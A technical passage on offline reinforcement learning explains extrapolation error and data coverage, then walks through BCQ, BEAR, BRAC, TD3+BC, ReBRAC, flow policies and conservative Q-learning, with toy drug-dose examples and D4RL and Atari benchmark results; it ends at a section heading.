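Differences in coverage account for most of the disagreement. An agent can learn less from ten million transitions collected by one policy than from five million collected by many. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) trained a DQN agent on Atari for 10 million steps, froze it, and used it to collect 10 million new transitions. Many of the algorithms they trained on this data, from a set that included QR-DQN and REM, did worse than the frozen policy. QR-DQN and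 REM did well on Agarwal and colleagues' 10% sample, which was half the size but came from the full history of a changing policy. The two setups differ in other respects, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the forked tandem runs support the same conclusion with tighter controls.

A log can have support for every action and still cover sequences of actions poorly. The frozen DQN policy acted at random 20% of the time in four episodes out of five, so every action had a non-zero probability in every state it reached. But in a game with 18 actions, a particular action that the policy did not prefer would appear a little under 1% of the time, and a particular pair of such actions in a row about once in 10,000 tries. A learned policy that departs from the frozen one for several steps therefore soon reaches states on which the log has very little data.

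A small action space is easier to cover. Fujimoto and colleagues found that DDPG could learn from just 5,000 steps of random behavior on two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. Pong, one of the games in which the tandem gap nearly vanished, has only three actions, and in many states the choice of action has no lasting effect.

Whether the failure appears depends on more than the number of possible actions. If each of Hopper's torques had ten settings, there would be 1,000 combinations, and a million steps could include each of them a thousand times. But the learner needs data on what those combinations do in each kind of state, including states that occur only when the robot is already hopping well, which random behavior rarely reaches. Yarats and colleagues' two-legged robot has six torques, or a million combinations at ten settings each, and TD3 still learned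 to walk from a million exploratory transitions. The exploration methods had spread the data over many states, and the networks could interpolate between nearby actions.

More data helps when it adds variety. In Yarats and colleagues' tests, every algorithm improved as the exploratory log grew from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, though gains on the running task were leveling off before performance reached its best. In Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments, the copied agents still failed despite an endless stream of data from a single frozen policy.

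Part of the original Hopper failure may also come from the critic's design. Fujimoto and colleagues' DDPG critic had two plain hidden layers and no layer normalization, which Yue and colleagues later used to keep a critic's values stable on Walker2d data. Better networks and algorithms can therefore learn from data with less coverage, but none of these experiments found one that works without coverage.

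Some organizations, such as hospitals, cannot safely collect exploratory data. Hospital records come from people pursuing one goal with fairly consistent habits, so the records are more like the task-directed logs on which TD3+BC performed better.

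## Limiting the policy to actions like those in the data

Further training on the log cannot correct the critic's value for C, so the simplest remedy is to stop using that value. Fujimoto and colleagues did this by changing one term in the Bellman target. Most later methods loosen this rule to make it work with neural networks and continuous actions.

### Choosing only among logged actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning keeps the usual table of values, but takes the maximum only over the actions that the log contains in the next state:

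Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ with (s′, a′) in the log of Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the old value toward the target. In s1 of the three-action example, the log contains A and B, so the maximum over logged actions is 2 and the target for s0 is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is the true value. The table still holds a 5 for C, but no target uses it. In the earlier state z, the value of continuing to s0 drops from 4.05 to 1.62, so the policy now takes the reward of 3 instead.

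The theorems about this rule need two definitions. A policy is batch-constrained if the log contains every state-action pair it visits. A log is coherent if it also contains a transition from every next state in it, unless the episode ended there. Logs of complete episodes are coherent. A log that contains the step from s0 to s1 but no action taken in s1 is not coherent, and the maximum at s1 would have no actions to range over.

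In a deterministic environment, one logged example of a state-action pair is enough to determine its outcome, so the policies without extrapolation error are exactly the batch-constrained ones. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that at least one such policy exists if the log is coherent and contains the start state. Batch-constrained Q-learning converges to the best of them if it keeps sampling every logged transition and shrinks the learning rate at a suitable pace. From any state in the log, the resulting policy does at least as well as the logged behavior, even if the log covers few of the possible actions. This works because M_B, the decision problem constructed from the log, agrees with the real one on every logged pair, so the algorithm solves a smaller problem exactly. When the log covers every state-action pair, the algorithm converges to Q*, as ordinary Q-learning does.

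This guarantee doesn't hold when outcomes are random, because model bias then affects logged actions too. Suppose s1 has a fourth action, D, which gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, and the log contains thousands of A's and B's but only one D, which happened to give 10. The algorithm values D at 10 and always picks it, for an average reward of −8, while copying the log averages about 1.5. Patients respond differently to the same drug, so in medicine the theorems help explain the idea but don't guarantee the result.

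### BCQ: candidates from a model of the log

Continuous actions, such as torques, hardly ever repeat exactly in the log, so the policy has to be limited to actions that are likely under a model of the log, rather than to actions that appear in it. The deep version of the algorithm, BCQ, uses four networks: a generative model, a perturbation network and two critics.

The generative model is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder compresses a logged state and action into a short random code, and a decoder reconstructs the action from the state and the code. A KL penalty keeps the distribution of codes close to a standard normal. After training, the decoder turns a state and a random code into an action that the behavior policy might have taken in that state. BCQ keeps these codes between −0.5 and 0.5, which avoids the more unusual ones.

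To act in a state, BCQ does the following:

1. It draws n = 10 candidate actions from the generative model.
2. The perturbation network shifts each candidate by at most Φ in each dimension, in whatever direction the critic rates higher. The original setting for Φ was 0.05, for torques between −1 and 1.
3. It takes the candidate that the first critic rates highest.

Both critics train on the same target, which combines their two estimates for each candidate a_i in the next state:

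r + γ · max over a_i of [ 0.75 · min(Q₁, Q₂) + 0.25 · max(Q₁, Q₂) ]

Suppose the critics assign one candidate values of 4 and 8, and another 5.5 and 5.5. The first has the higher average, but its combined value is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5, so the policy chooses the second, whose combined value is 5.5. The weighting favors actions on which the critics agree, since disagreement is a rough sign of little data. It does not lower the value of C, which both critics may put at 5, so only the generative model keeps C out.

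The settings n and Φ move BCQ between imitation and plain Q-learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy takes whatever action the generative model produces, so in s1 it takes A and B half the time each, for an average of 1.5. With n = 10 and Φ = 0, it picks B unless all ten draws are A, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If Φ is positive, the perturbation moves actions toward higher critic values. The straight-line critic rates a dose of x units at x, so a Φ of 0.05 moves the best candidate from 2 units to 2.05, where the critic's estimate is probably still close. A Φ of 3 moves it to 5 units, which is C. As n and Φ grow, the policy approaches one that maximizes the critic over all actions.

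### How far n draws can move the policy

The effect of n has a simple upper limit. Let G(a) be the probability that the generative model produces action a in some state, and set Φ to 0. BCQ can choose a only if a is among the n draws. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − G(a))ⁿ, which is never more than n · G(a), because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. So

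π(a) ≤ n · G(a)

If the model gives an action a probability of 0.001, that action appears in about 1% of sets of ten draws, so the policy can choose it no more often than that, however much the critic overrates it. For continuous actions, the same limit applies to the probability of any region of the action space. With n draws, the ratio of the policy's probability to the model's, π(a)/G(a), never exceeds n, so KL(π‖G) is at most ln n, or about 2.3 for ten draws.

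However, this method only limits the policy to actions the generative model produces, and the model can be wrong about the behavior policy. Suppose it produces C by mistake 1% of the time and splits the rest evenly between A and B. The critic rates C highest, so the policy picks C whenever it appears. With one draw, the average reward in s1 is 1.39. With ten draws, C appears in 9.6% of sets and the average drops to about 0.85. With a hundred, C appears in 63% and the average is about −5.6. More draws help only while the critic ranks the rare candidates better than chance.

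The limit also applies to each decision separately. With ten draws per decision, a particular sequence of five actions can become up to 10⁵ times more likely than it was under the model, so a policy that looks close to the data at every step can still reach states that the log barely covers.

### What BCQ achieved

Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on the final-buffer, concurrent and expert-data experiments in which DDPG had failed. They added a fourth experiment, "imperfect demonstrations", with only 100,000 transitions from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and otherwise added noise (standard deviation 0.3) to its actions. The baselines included DDPG, a version of DQN that chose each torque from ten values, and two forms of behavioral cloning.

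BCQ was the only algorithm that matched or beat the behavior policy in all four experiments. It used the same settings throughout, and its value estimates were stable. Cloning beat it on the expert data, where there was nothing to improve on. On the imperfect demonstrations, BCQ did much better than the noisy expert, while the other methods performed poorly. That log mixed the expert's good actions with random ones, which a critic can tell apart but a cloned policy reproduces together.

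Raising Φ on expert data lowered returns and made the value estimates less stable, which supports their explanation of the earlier failures. With slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates also sometimes became unstable after 750,000 updates in the concurrent experiment on HalfCheetah, possibly because the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the data.

Sampling candidate actions is unnecessary in Atari games, because a network can output the probability of every action. In their Atari benchmark, Fujimoto and colleagues allow an action only if its estimated probability is more than 0.3 times that of the most likely action, and then choose the allowed action with the highest value. The method would become Q-learning with a threshold of 0 and imitation with a threshold of 1. On data collected by one frozen DQN policy, this version beat every other method they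 tested, including QR-DQN and REM, in all nine games. In most games, though, it only matched the frozen policy with its random moves removed.

The threshold probably explains much of this. In a game with 18 actions, the frozen policy chose its preferred action with a probability of about 0.85 and each of the others with a probability of a little under 0.01. With an accurate model of these probabilities, the threshold would exclude every action except the preferred one. The critic therefore had almost no choice of actions, even though the behavior policy's support contained all 18.

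### Matching the support or matching the probabilities

Fujimoto and colleagues described the Atari result as closer to "robust imitation" than to reinforcement learning. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues had already made a similar complaint about BCQ on continuous tasks in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019). They argued that a policy needs to stay inside the behavior policy's support but does not need to choose actions there with similar probabilities.

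The difference is largest when the behavior policy is mostly random. Suppose a state has ten actions, the behavior policy picks each equally often, and one gives a reward of 10 while the rest give 0. The best action is clear from the log. A policy that matches the behavior policy's probabilities gets an average reward of 1, and one that only has to stay in the support gets 10. If a constraint limits KL(π‖β) to 0.5, the policy can choose the best action only about half the time, for an average of about 5. If the policy chooses among ten draws from an accurate generative model, as in BCQ without perturbation, the draws include the best action 65% of the time, for an average of 6.5. None of these restrictions prevents any error here, because the log contains plenty of data on all ten actions.

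Kumar and colleagues formalize the choice with a set Π of policies from which the learner may pick. They bound the average gap between the learned and the best possible value as follows:

gap ≤ γ / (1 − γ)² · [ C(Π) · δ + (1 − γ)/γ · α(Π) ]

δ is the critic's largest error in fitting its targets over the policies in Π. C(Π) measures how far policies in Π can stray from the logged states, and is 1 if Π contains only a single behavior policy. The last term, α(Π), is the loss from excluding better policies (here α is not a learning rate). In the three-action example, allowing only the behavior policy gives α(Π) = 1.8 − 1.35 = 0.45, since the learner must take A half the time. Allowing every policy that chooses only between A and B reduces α(Π) to 0. Allowing C as well gains nothing and introduces an error of 15.

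They then choose Π as the policies that never take an action whose probability under β is below a threshold ε, and show that C(Π) is finite for this set. The bound is very loose. It grows with 1/f, where f is the smallest share of the data from any reachable state, and for γ = 0.99 and f = 0.001 the limit on C(Π) can be about 99,000 times that of the behavior policy. The bound helps explain what is lost by widening or narrowing the constraint, but it gives little information about the size of the error in practice.

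Their algorithm, BEAR, does not enforce the threshold directly, because nobody knows β. It compares a few actions sampled from the learned policy with a few sampled from a model of the behavior policy, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A kernel function k scores how similar two actions are, and the squared distance is

MMD² = average k within the policy's samples − 2 · average k across the two sets + average k within the behavior samples

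With many samples, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only if the two distributions are the same. With four or five, it cannot measure differences in their shapes accurately. In numerical simulations, samples from a normal distribution were about as close to samples from a uniform distribution over the same range as to a second set from the same normal distribution, and sometimes slightly closer, while samples from a uniform distribution over a wider range were further away. A noisy estimate from a few samples therefore acts roughly as a support constraint. BEAR trains the actor to maximize the lowest of several critics' estimates while keeping the average MMD below 0.05, and adjusts the weight of this constraint during training.

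Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on a million transitions from random, partly trained ("medium") and near-optimal policies. BCQ did well on the near-optimal data and poorly on the random data, and its returns on the medium data were often close to those of plain behavior cloning. TD3 often did well on the random data, where every action has support, but failed on the near-optimal data. BEAR did well on all three kinds, although its performance sometimes declined in long runs. Replacing BEAR's MMD constraint with a KL constraint made the values diverge on Hopper and Walker2d with medium data. The KL version remained worse there even after extensive tuning, but it learned faster on HalfCheetah.

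### Taking the methods apart

BCQ and BEAR differ in many details besides the constraint, such as the number of critics and how they combine them. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a common framework, BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic), in which they could change one part at a time. The actor maximizes

Q(s, a) − α · D( π(·|s), β(·|s) )

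where D is a measure of distance between policies and α now sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can stop there, which they call policy regularization, or it can also enter the critic's target:

r + γ · [ Q(s′, a′) − α · D( π(·|s′), β(·|s′) ) ]

They call this version a value penalty. It makes a state less attractive if the policy would have to depart from the data there. In s1, always choosing B has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, from the behavior policy. With α = 0.5, the target for s0 falls from 1.8 to 0.9 × (2 − 0.35) = 1.49. (Conservative Q-learning, a different approach, lowers the critic's values for the unseen actions themselves.)

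For each of four simulated bodies, Wu and colleagues collected five datasets of a million transitions from a partly trained policy with different kinds of noise. They tried six actor learning rates and five penalty strengths for each variant and kept the combination with the best average. The table shows returns averaged over the five datasets. SAC (soft actor-critic) is a standard algorithm that does not constrain the policy toward the data.

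| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly trained policy, without noise | 1,241 | 4,206 | 1,202 | 1,439 |
| Behavioral cloning | 1,251 | 3,908 | 559 | 1,205 |
| SAC | −918 | 5,883 | 453 | 140 |
| BCQ | 1,781 | 5,559 | 1,603 | 1,959 |
| BEAR | 2,015 | 5,326 | 1,476 | 2,536 |
| KL penalty on the actor only | 2,233 | 6,074 | 2,040 | 2,860 |
| KL penalty on the actor and the target | 2,561 | 6,169 | 2,389 | 3,096 |

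BEAR's Hopper average includes one dataset on which it scored 0. Even without that dataset, the plain KL penalties did better than both earlier methods on every simulated robot.

Returns were similar whether the distance was measured by MMD, either of two estimates of the KL divergence, or the Wasserstein distance (which measures how far one would have to move actions to turn one policy into the other). Two further distances designed to match only the support did not clearly help. Taking the minimum of two critics worked about as well as BCQ's weighted mixture, and four critics were only marginally better than two. Wu and colleagues also found that at BEAR's recommended threshold, the weight on its constraint kept rising during training, which means the policy almost never satisfied the constraint. BEAR was in effect applying a large, growing penalty, and a fixed penalty worked slightly better.

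These results weaken the case that support matching explains BEAR's scores, but they do not refute the ten-action argument. Wu and colleagues suggest that a robot's random actions quickly lead it to different states, so a log has many states but little variety of actions in any one of them, and that the distinction may matter more in smaller problems. Each of their datasets also came mostly from a partly trained policy, and none came from a wholly random one, where the argument predicts the largest difference.

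The two groups may disagree about KL because they tuned it differently. Wu and colleagues found that KL looked worse than MMD when they reused the settings that suited MMD, but the difference disappeared once each had its own settings. Kumar and colleagues tuned the weight of their KL constraint but do not report a separate search over the actor's learning rate, which had a large effect in the BRAC experiments.

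The value penalty performed slightly better than policy regularization but was slightly more sensitive to its settings. On the Atari benchmark, KL-control, an earlier method with a KL penalty in its target, often started well and then collapsed as its value estimates diverged toward large negative numbers. Penalizing only the actor does not guarantee stability either. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that, under mild assumptions, learned values can still diverge when the policy update includes a penalty toward the behavior policy. To address this, it adds a term to the critic's loss that penalizes steep gradients.

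### TD3+BC: one added term

If so many of the details are unnecessary, a much simpler method should work. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, took TD3 and added the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one to the actor's objective:

π = argmax over π of the average over logged (s, a) of [ λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ]

This method needs no model of the behavior policy because it uses the logged action instead. The only other change is to rescale each feature of the state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the log. Larger critic values would shift the balance between the Q term and the imitation term, so the method divides Q by its average absolute value in the batch, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes. It then multiplies the result by a constant, normally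 2.5, but in tests with two simulated robot hands, *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports better results with 0.2, which gives imitation much more weight.

In the drug example, suppose the policy may choose any dose x in s1. With the straight-line critic, it maximizes λx minus the average of (x − 1)² and (x − 2)², so the best x is 1.5 + λ/2. If λ is 1, the policy gives two units, the best logged dose. If λ is 7, it gives five units, or C. If λ is 0, it gives 1.5 units, a dose that is not in the log.

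On D4RL, Fujimoto and Gu found that TD3+BC matched the best algorithms of the time in less than half their running time. When they removed the minor implementation changes from two more elaborate methods, Conservative Q-learning and Fisher-BRC, performance dropped sharply on many tasks. The main idea of each method therefore accounted for only part of its score, which makes comparisons between such methods hard to interpret.

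Fujimoto and Gu also found that TD3+BC, like the other offline methods, produces policies with inconsistent performance. After training, a policy's worst episode out of ten was often far below its average, and the average changed a lot between evaluations near the end of training. TD3 trained online showed neither problem. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that offline policies generalize poorly to states that come up only when the policies are run. A hospital that has to commit to one policy would not see this variation in the average score.

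TD3+BC is still the usual reference point. The introductory text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to show the basic trade-off of offline learning in a single line.

Tarasov and colleagues returned to the same design in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Their version, ReBRAC, puts the squared penalty in both the actor's objective and the critic's target, as in BRAC's value penalty, with a separate weight for each. It also includes several improvements from other work, such as deeper networks, larger batches and critic layer normalization, which kept Yue and colleagues' values stable.

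The table shows normalized scores on D4RL's hammer task. Policies were trained with different settings, and each score is the average result of trying one of them at random, or of trying five at random and keeping the best. IQL (implicit Q-learning) belongs to another family of methods, which never evaluate unseen actions. Some of the "cloned" data came from humans.

| Data | Policies tried | TD3+BC | IQL | ReBRAC |
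|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Human | 5 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Cloned | 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Cloned | 5 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Expert | 1 | 60.2 | 128.7 | 101.9 |
| Expert | 5 | 119.2 | 129.8 | 132.6 |

ReBRAC beats TD3+BC in every row, but no method in the table solves the task from human demonstrations. With expert data, the choice of settings matters more than the choice of algorithm. A randomly chosen TD3+BC policy scores 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 55, while the best of five is about as good as a typical IQL policy.

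### Policies that can represent several good actions

The 1.5-unit dose illustrates a weakness of the squared penalty. If half the drivers in a log pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the action with the smallest average squared distance from theirs is to drive into the obstacle. Many earlier actors output one action or a single bell curve, and neither can represent two separate choices. BCQ's generative model was partly meant to solve this problem, and newer work replaces it with diffusion and flow models, which can represent much more complicated distributions.

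A flow policy turns random noise into an action over several small steps. During training, the network receives a point on the straight line between a random noise vector and a logged action, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action. Following the predicted directions from fresh noise then produces actions distributed roughly as in the log. In s1, the policy would produce doses of about one unit or about two units, and hardly any in between.

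Such a model only imitates, and pushing it toward actions that the critic rates highly is awkward, because the gradient has to pass back through every step. Flow Q-learning, which Park, Li and Levine introduced in 2025, avoids this by training a second network that maps the noise z to an action in a single step. The objective resembles that of TD3+BC, except that the output of the flow model, F(s, z), takes the place of the logged action:

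maximize λ · Q(s, μ(s, z)) − (μ(s, z) − F(s, z))²

With λ = 0.1 and the straight-line critic, TD3+BC gives 1.55 units. The one-step policy gives 1.05 or 2.05, depending on the noise, so it stays near doses in the data. But it still gives the lower dose half the time. Raising the one-unit dose to two units requires λ = 2, which also raises the two-unit dose to three. The penalty limits how far each action can move from a logged one, so it works best when the better action is close by.

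Selecting actions with a critic avoids this problem because the critic can discard the lower dose altogether. This is BCQ's procedure without the perturbation, and it is used in robotics. Large robot models learn by imitating many thousands of demonstrations, and changing their weights with reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to keep the weights fixed, sample several candidate actions from the model, and use a critic trained on logged data to choose among them. Nakamoto and colleagues did this in 2024 with existing general-purpose robot models, and later work has combined this best-of-n selection with flow policies.

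The n-draw limit also applies here, with the robot model as G. Many of these models output a block of consecutive movements at once, which tightens the limit. If the critic chooses among ten blocks of ten movements, any particular block becomes at most ten times likelier, whereas choosing among ten options at every movement could make the same sequence up to 10¹⁰ times likelier. However, the critic can only choose among the samples the model produces. If the model would produce the right movement once in ten thousand tries, a set of ten samples will contain it about one time in a thousand.

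## Conservative Q-learning: lowering the value of unseen actions

A policy constraint keeps the learner away from C, but the critic still rates C at 5, which can cause problems later. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained BEAR on expert data for Hopper and found that the critic's highest value among random actions exceeded its values for logged actions. The gap grew during training, and the policy eventually got worse despite the constraint. Their method, CQL, leaves the policy unconstrained and lowers the critic's values for actions the policy would otherwise favor.

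### Building the loss

CQL starts from the usual Bellman error, the squared gap between Q(s, a) and its target y. This term does not constrain the value of C, because no logged transition contains C.

The next term does. In each logged state, pick some distribution μ over actions and add α times the average value of Q under μ to the loss. Minimizing the loss now pushes down the values of whatever actions μ favors, and α sets how hard. On its own this also drags down logged actions, so a third term raises the values of the actions that the behavior policy β took:

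loss = α · [ average Q(s, a) with a from μ − average Q(s, a) with a from β ] + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − y)²

The remaining choice is μ. The actions most in need of lowering are those that the critic currently rates highest, since the policy will move toward them. Kumar and colleagues therefore let μ maximize its own average Q-value plus its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The solution makes μ(a) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), and putting it back into the loss gives the form used in practice:

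loss = α · average over logged s of [ ln Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)) − average Q(s, a) with a from β ] + ½ · average of (Q(s, a) − y)²

The log-sum-exp behaves like a soft maximum. For the critic's values of 1, 2 and 5 in s1, it equals 5.07, and μ puts 94% of its probability on C.

The sum cannot be computed exactly for continuous actions, so Kumar and colleagues estimate it from ten random actions and ten from the current policy. They need no model of the behavior policy because they can estimate the average under β from the logged actions. The change to a standard SAC implementation is about 20 lines of code.

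### The three-action example

Take a table with one entry per action, A and B logged equally often, and α = 1. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each entry must be zero. For a logged action with reward r(a), this condition is

α · (μ(a) − β(a)) + β(a) · (Q(a) − r(a)) = 0, so Q(a) = r(a) − α · (μ(a)/β(a) − 1)

An action loses value if μ gives it more probability than the log does, and gains value if μ gives it less.

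For C, β(C) is 0, so the slope is just α · μ(C). This is always positive, so every training step lowers C's value and the loss has no minimum. The descent slows as C's value falls, because μ(C) shrinks with it. When the Q-values are stored in a table, each further drop of 1 eventually takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

Once C's share is negligible, μ(A) and μ(B) add up to 1, and the condition gives Q(A) = 2 − 2μ(A) and Q(B) = 3 − 2μ(B). Because μ depends on the difference between the two Q-values, μ and Q have to be solved for together. The solution is μ(A) = 0.376 and μ(B) = 0.624, with Q(A) ≈ 1.25 and Q(B) ≈ 1.75. The average of the two Q-values is still 1.5, the average logged reward.

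The critic now correctly ranks B as the best action in s1. The state s0 has only one action, so the two penalty terms cancel there, and its estimated value is 0.9 × 1.75 = 1.58, slightly below the true 1.8. The unpenalized critic's estimate was 4.5.

The penalty has also halved the gap between the values of A and B, from 1 to about 0.5. A larger penalty weight α shrinks it further, to roughly 1/(1 + α). At α = 5, the fixed setting that Kumar and colleagues tried on the robot tasks, the gap is 0.17. A policy that always takes the highest-valued action still picks B, but SAC's actor chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their values, so it would pick B only 54% of the time. Its average reward in s1 would be 1.54, hardly better than copying the log.

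### What the theorems bound

Kumar and colleagues prove two lower bounds for tables. Write S[x] for the discounted sum of a quantity x along the path that policy π takes (in matrix form, S is (I − γP^π)⁻¹, where P^π holds the transition probabilities under π). Theorem 3.1 concerns the loss with only the push-down term. With high probability, for every logged state and every action,

Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q^π(s, a) − α · S[ μ/β ](s, a) + S[ c · R_max / ((1 − γ)√n) ](s, a)

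Q̂ is the learned value, n is the number of times the state-action pair appears in the log, R_max is the largest possible reward, and c depends on how variable the outcomes are. The last term accounts for the chance that the logged outcomes were lucky. If α is large enough for the penalty to exceed this term, every learned value is at or below the true one. The α needed for this gets smaller as the log grows.

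Theorem 3.2 adds the push-up term and sets μ = π. It bounds only V̂(s), the average learned value of the actions that π takes in a state:

V̂(s) ≤ V^π(s) − α · S[ average over π of (π/β − 1) ](s) + S[ c · R_max / ((1 − γ)√n) ](s)

n is the number of visits to the state. The average inside the penalty equals Σ (π − β)²/β, the chi-squared divergence, which is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The bound is tighter because the penalty at each step is smaller by exactly α. Over an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, the difference adds up to 10α.

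Suppose π always picks B and α is 1. The push-down term alone would give B a value of 0. With the push-up term, B gets 1, below its true value of 2, as the theorem guarantees. But A gets 2, above its true value of 1, so the bound doesn't hold for each action separately. A policy that switched immediately to the highest-valued action would now pick A, and the next round of training would penalize A instead. This is one reason a further theorem requires the policy to change slowly, and why Kumar and colleagues mostly set the actor's learning rate to a tenth of the critic's.

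They also show that the push-up term must use β. With any other distribution, some policy exists whose value the critic overestimates.

The proofs assume that every action has a non-zero probability in the data, because the penalty divides by β(a). If doctors gave a drug in one case in 10,000 and μ would give it in 1% of cases, the ratio is 100 and the bound is finite. For C, β(a) is zero, so the ratio is undefined. Kumar and colleagues replace the count-based term for missing pairs with a very large finite number, and suggest clamping extreme values at ±2R_max/(1 − γ), which is ±200 in the toy problem. The guarantee is therefore weaker for absent actions than for rare ones, although absent actions cause the worst extrapolation errors. The argument for C rests instead on the slope computed above, which always points down.

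That argument also needs a critic that can lower its value for C without changing its values for A and B. The straight-line critic from the drug example cannot. With α = 1, the line that minimizes the CQL loss gives A a value of 1.68, B 1.32 and C 0.22. C no longer has the highest value, but the policy now chooses A over B. A straight line always has its highest value at one of the extreme doses, so no value of α could make the policy choose B. Neural networks are far more flexible, but their values for different actions still move together to some extent. Kumar and colleagues extend Theorem 3.2 to linear critics and to networks that take a single small training step at a time, provided α is large enough, and they leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to later work.

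Another result connects CQL to policy constraints. In the tabular setting, the policy that maximizes the CQL critic's value estimate also maximizes return in M_B, the decision problem built from the log, minus a penalty proportional to the policy's chi-squared divergence from β. This is BRAC's value penalty with a different divergence. CQL applies it without estimating β, though the equivalence is only approximate for practical critics.

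### Scores, and the gap between estimated and true value

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on D4RL against BEAR, two forms of BRAC, plain SAC and behavioral cloning. The table gives normalized scores, averaged over four runs, for the log-sum-exp version of CQL and the best of the other methods.

| Dataset | Best other method | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 45.5 (BRAC) | 44.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 11.3 (cloning) | 98.7 |
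| HalfCheetah, random and expert mixed | 53.0 (SAC) | 92.5 |
| Walker2d, random and expert mixed | 2.7 (BRAC) | 91.1 |
| AntMaze, medium maze, "play" data | 0.0 (all) | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large maze, "play" data | 0.0 (all) | 15.8 |
| Kitchen, partial | 33.8 (cloning) | 49.8 |
| Pen, human | 34.4 (cloning) | 37.5 |
| Pen, cloned | 56.9 (cloning) | 39.2 |

CQL performed about as well as the best earlier method on data from a single policy. It made large gains on data from mixtures of policies and in the mazes, where a learner has to pick out good behavior from a log that also contains a lot of other behavior. Every method scored close to zero on the hand tasks other than the pen, and CQL's best score on those tasks was 9.9, for opening the door.

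The size of the gains is less certain than it appears from the table. The scores for the other methods came from the D4RL benchmark's creators, while Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL themselves. CQL's scores also vary between reruns. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) reports 88.7 on Hopper medium-replay, compared with 48.6 originally, and 17.5 on HalfCheetah random, compared with 35.4. Fujimoto and Gu found that part of CQL's performance depended on implementation details unrelated to its penalty.

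On Atari, Kumar and colleagues compared CQL with QR-DQN and REM, which had both done well on the full logs without any constraint. Trained on 1% of the data, CQL scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the better of the other two, and 61 on Breakout, compared with 11. With 10% of the data, its lead on Q*bert was much smaller, and it fell slightly behind on Seaquest and Asterix. The penalty weight was 4 for the 1% log and 1 for the 10% log.

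They also checked whether the critic's estimates are really below the true values. The next table gives the estimated value minus the true discounted return on three Hopper datasets, so a negative number means the critic underestimated its policy's value.

| Dataset | CQL | Push-down term only | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Medium-replay | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
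| Medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

Both versions of CQL always gave estimates below the true value, and the push-up term brought the estimate closer to it, as the theorems predict. Taking the lowest of several critics, a common remedy for overestimation, failed badly here. All three datasets involve the same robot, so the results are weak evidence of how tight the bound is in other settings.

### Uneven logs

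The toy log contained A and B equally often. Suppose instead that doctors chose A 90% of the time and B 10%. With α still equal to 1, the same condition gives A a value of 1.20 and B a value of 0.23. The log contains thousands of correct records of B's reward, yet the critic ranks B below A, so the policy chooses A and receives a reward of 1 instead of 2.

The penalty depends on μ(a)/β(a), and a rare action has a small β(a) even if its outcomes are well documented. At α = 1, the ranking of A and B reverses whenever B makes up less than about 29% of the log. If B makes up 10% of the log, α would have to be below about 0.23 to keep B ranked above A.

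*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) tested CQL for this weakness on million-transition datasets that mixed random and expert data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah. CQL's score dropped as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. This fits the paper's explanation that abundant poor data outweigh the good, but some of the drop may be due to having fewer expert transitions, which fell from 500,000 to 100,000. But CQL had done very well on even mixtures in the original experiments, where most other methods scored close to zero.

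Zhang and colleagues multiply the push-up term by 1 + δ(s), where δ(s) is the chi-squared divergence between the learned and behavior policies in that state, up to a cap. This tightens the lower bound, but when the values are stored in a table, it raises the value of every logged action in a state by the same amount, α · δ(s), so it would not put B back above A. Their second change, which seems more relevant to the example, is to group the transitions into clusters and sample more often from small clusters. This in effect changes β. If it made A and B equally common in the samples, the values would return to 1.25 and 1.75. They report that the combined method matches or beats earlier ones on most D4RL tasks.

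CQL is also sensitive to the weight α. Kim and Oh found that its score on Walker2d changed sharply with α, and they cite three earlier papers that make the same complaint. Kumar and colleagues had offered a partial remedy that adjusts α during training to keep the gap between the soft maximum and the logged values near a chosen threshold. It did better than a fixed weight on the robot tasks and much better in AntMaze. However, the user still has to choose the threshold, which Kumar and colleagues set to 10 for the locomotion tasks and 5 for the kitchen and hand tasks. Choosing such settings without running the policy is difficult for offline methods in general.

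### Values that fall too far, and Cal-QL

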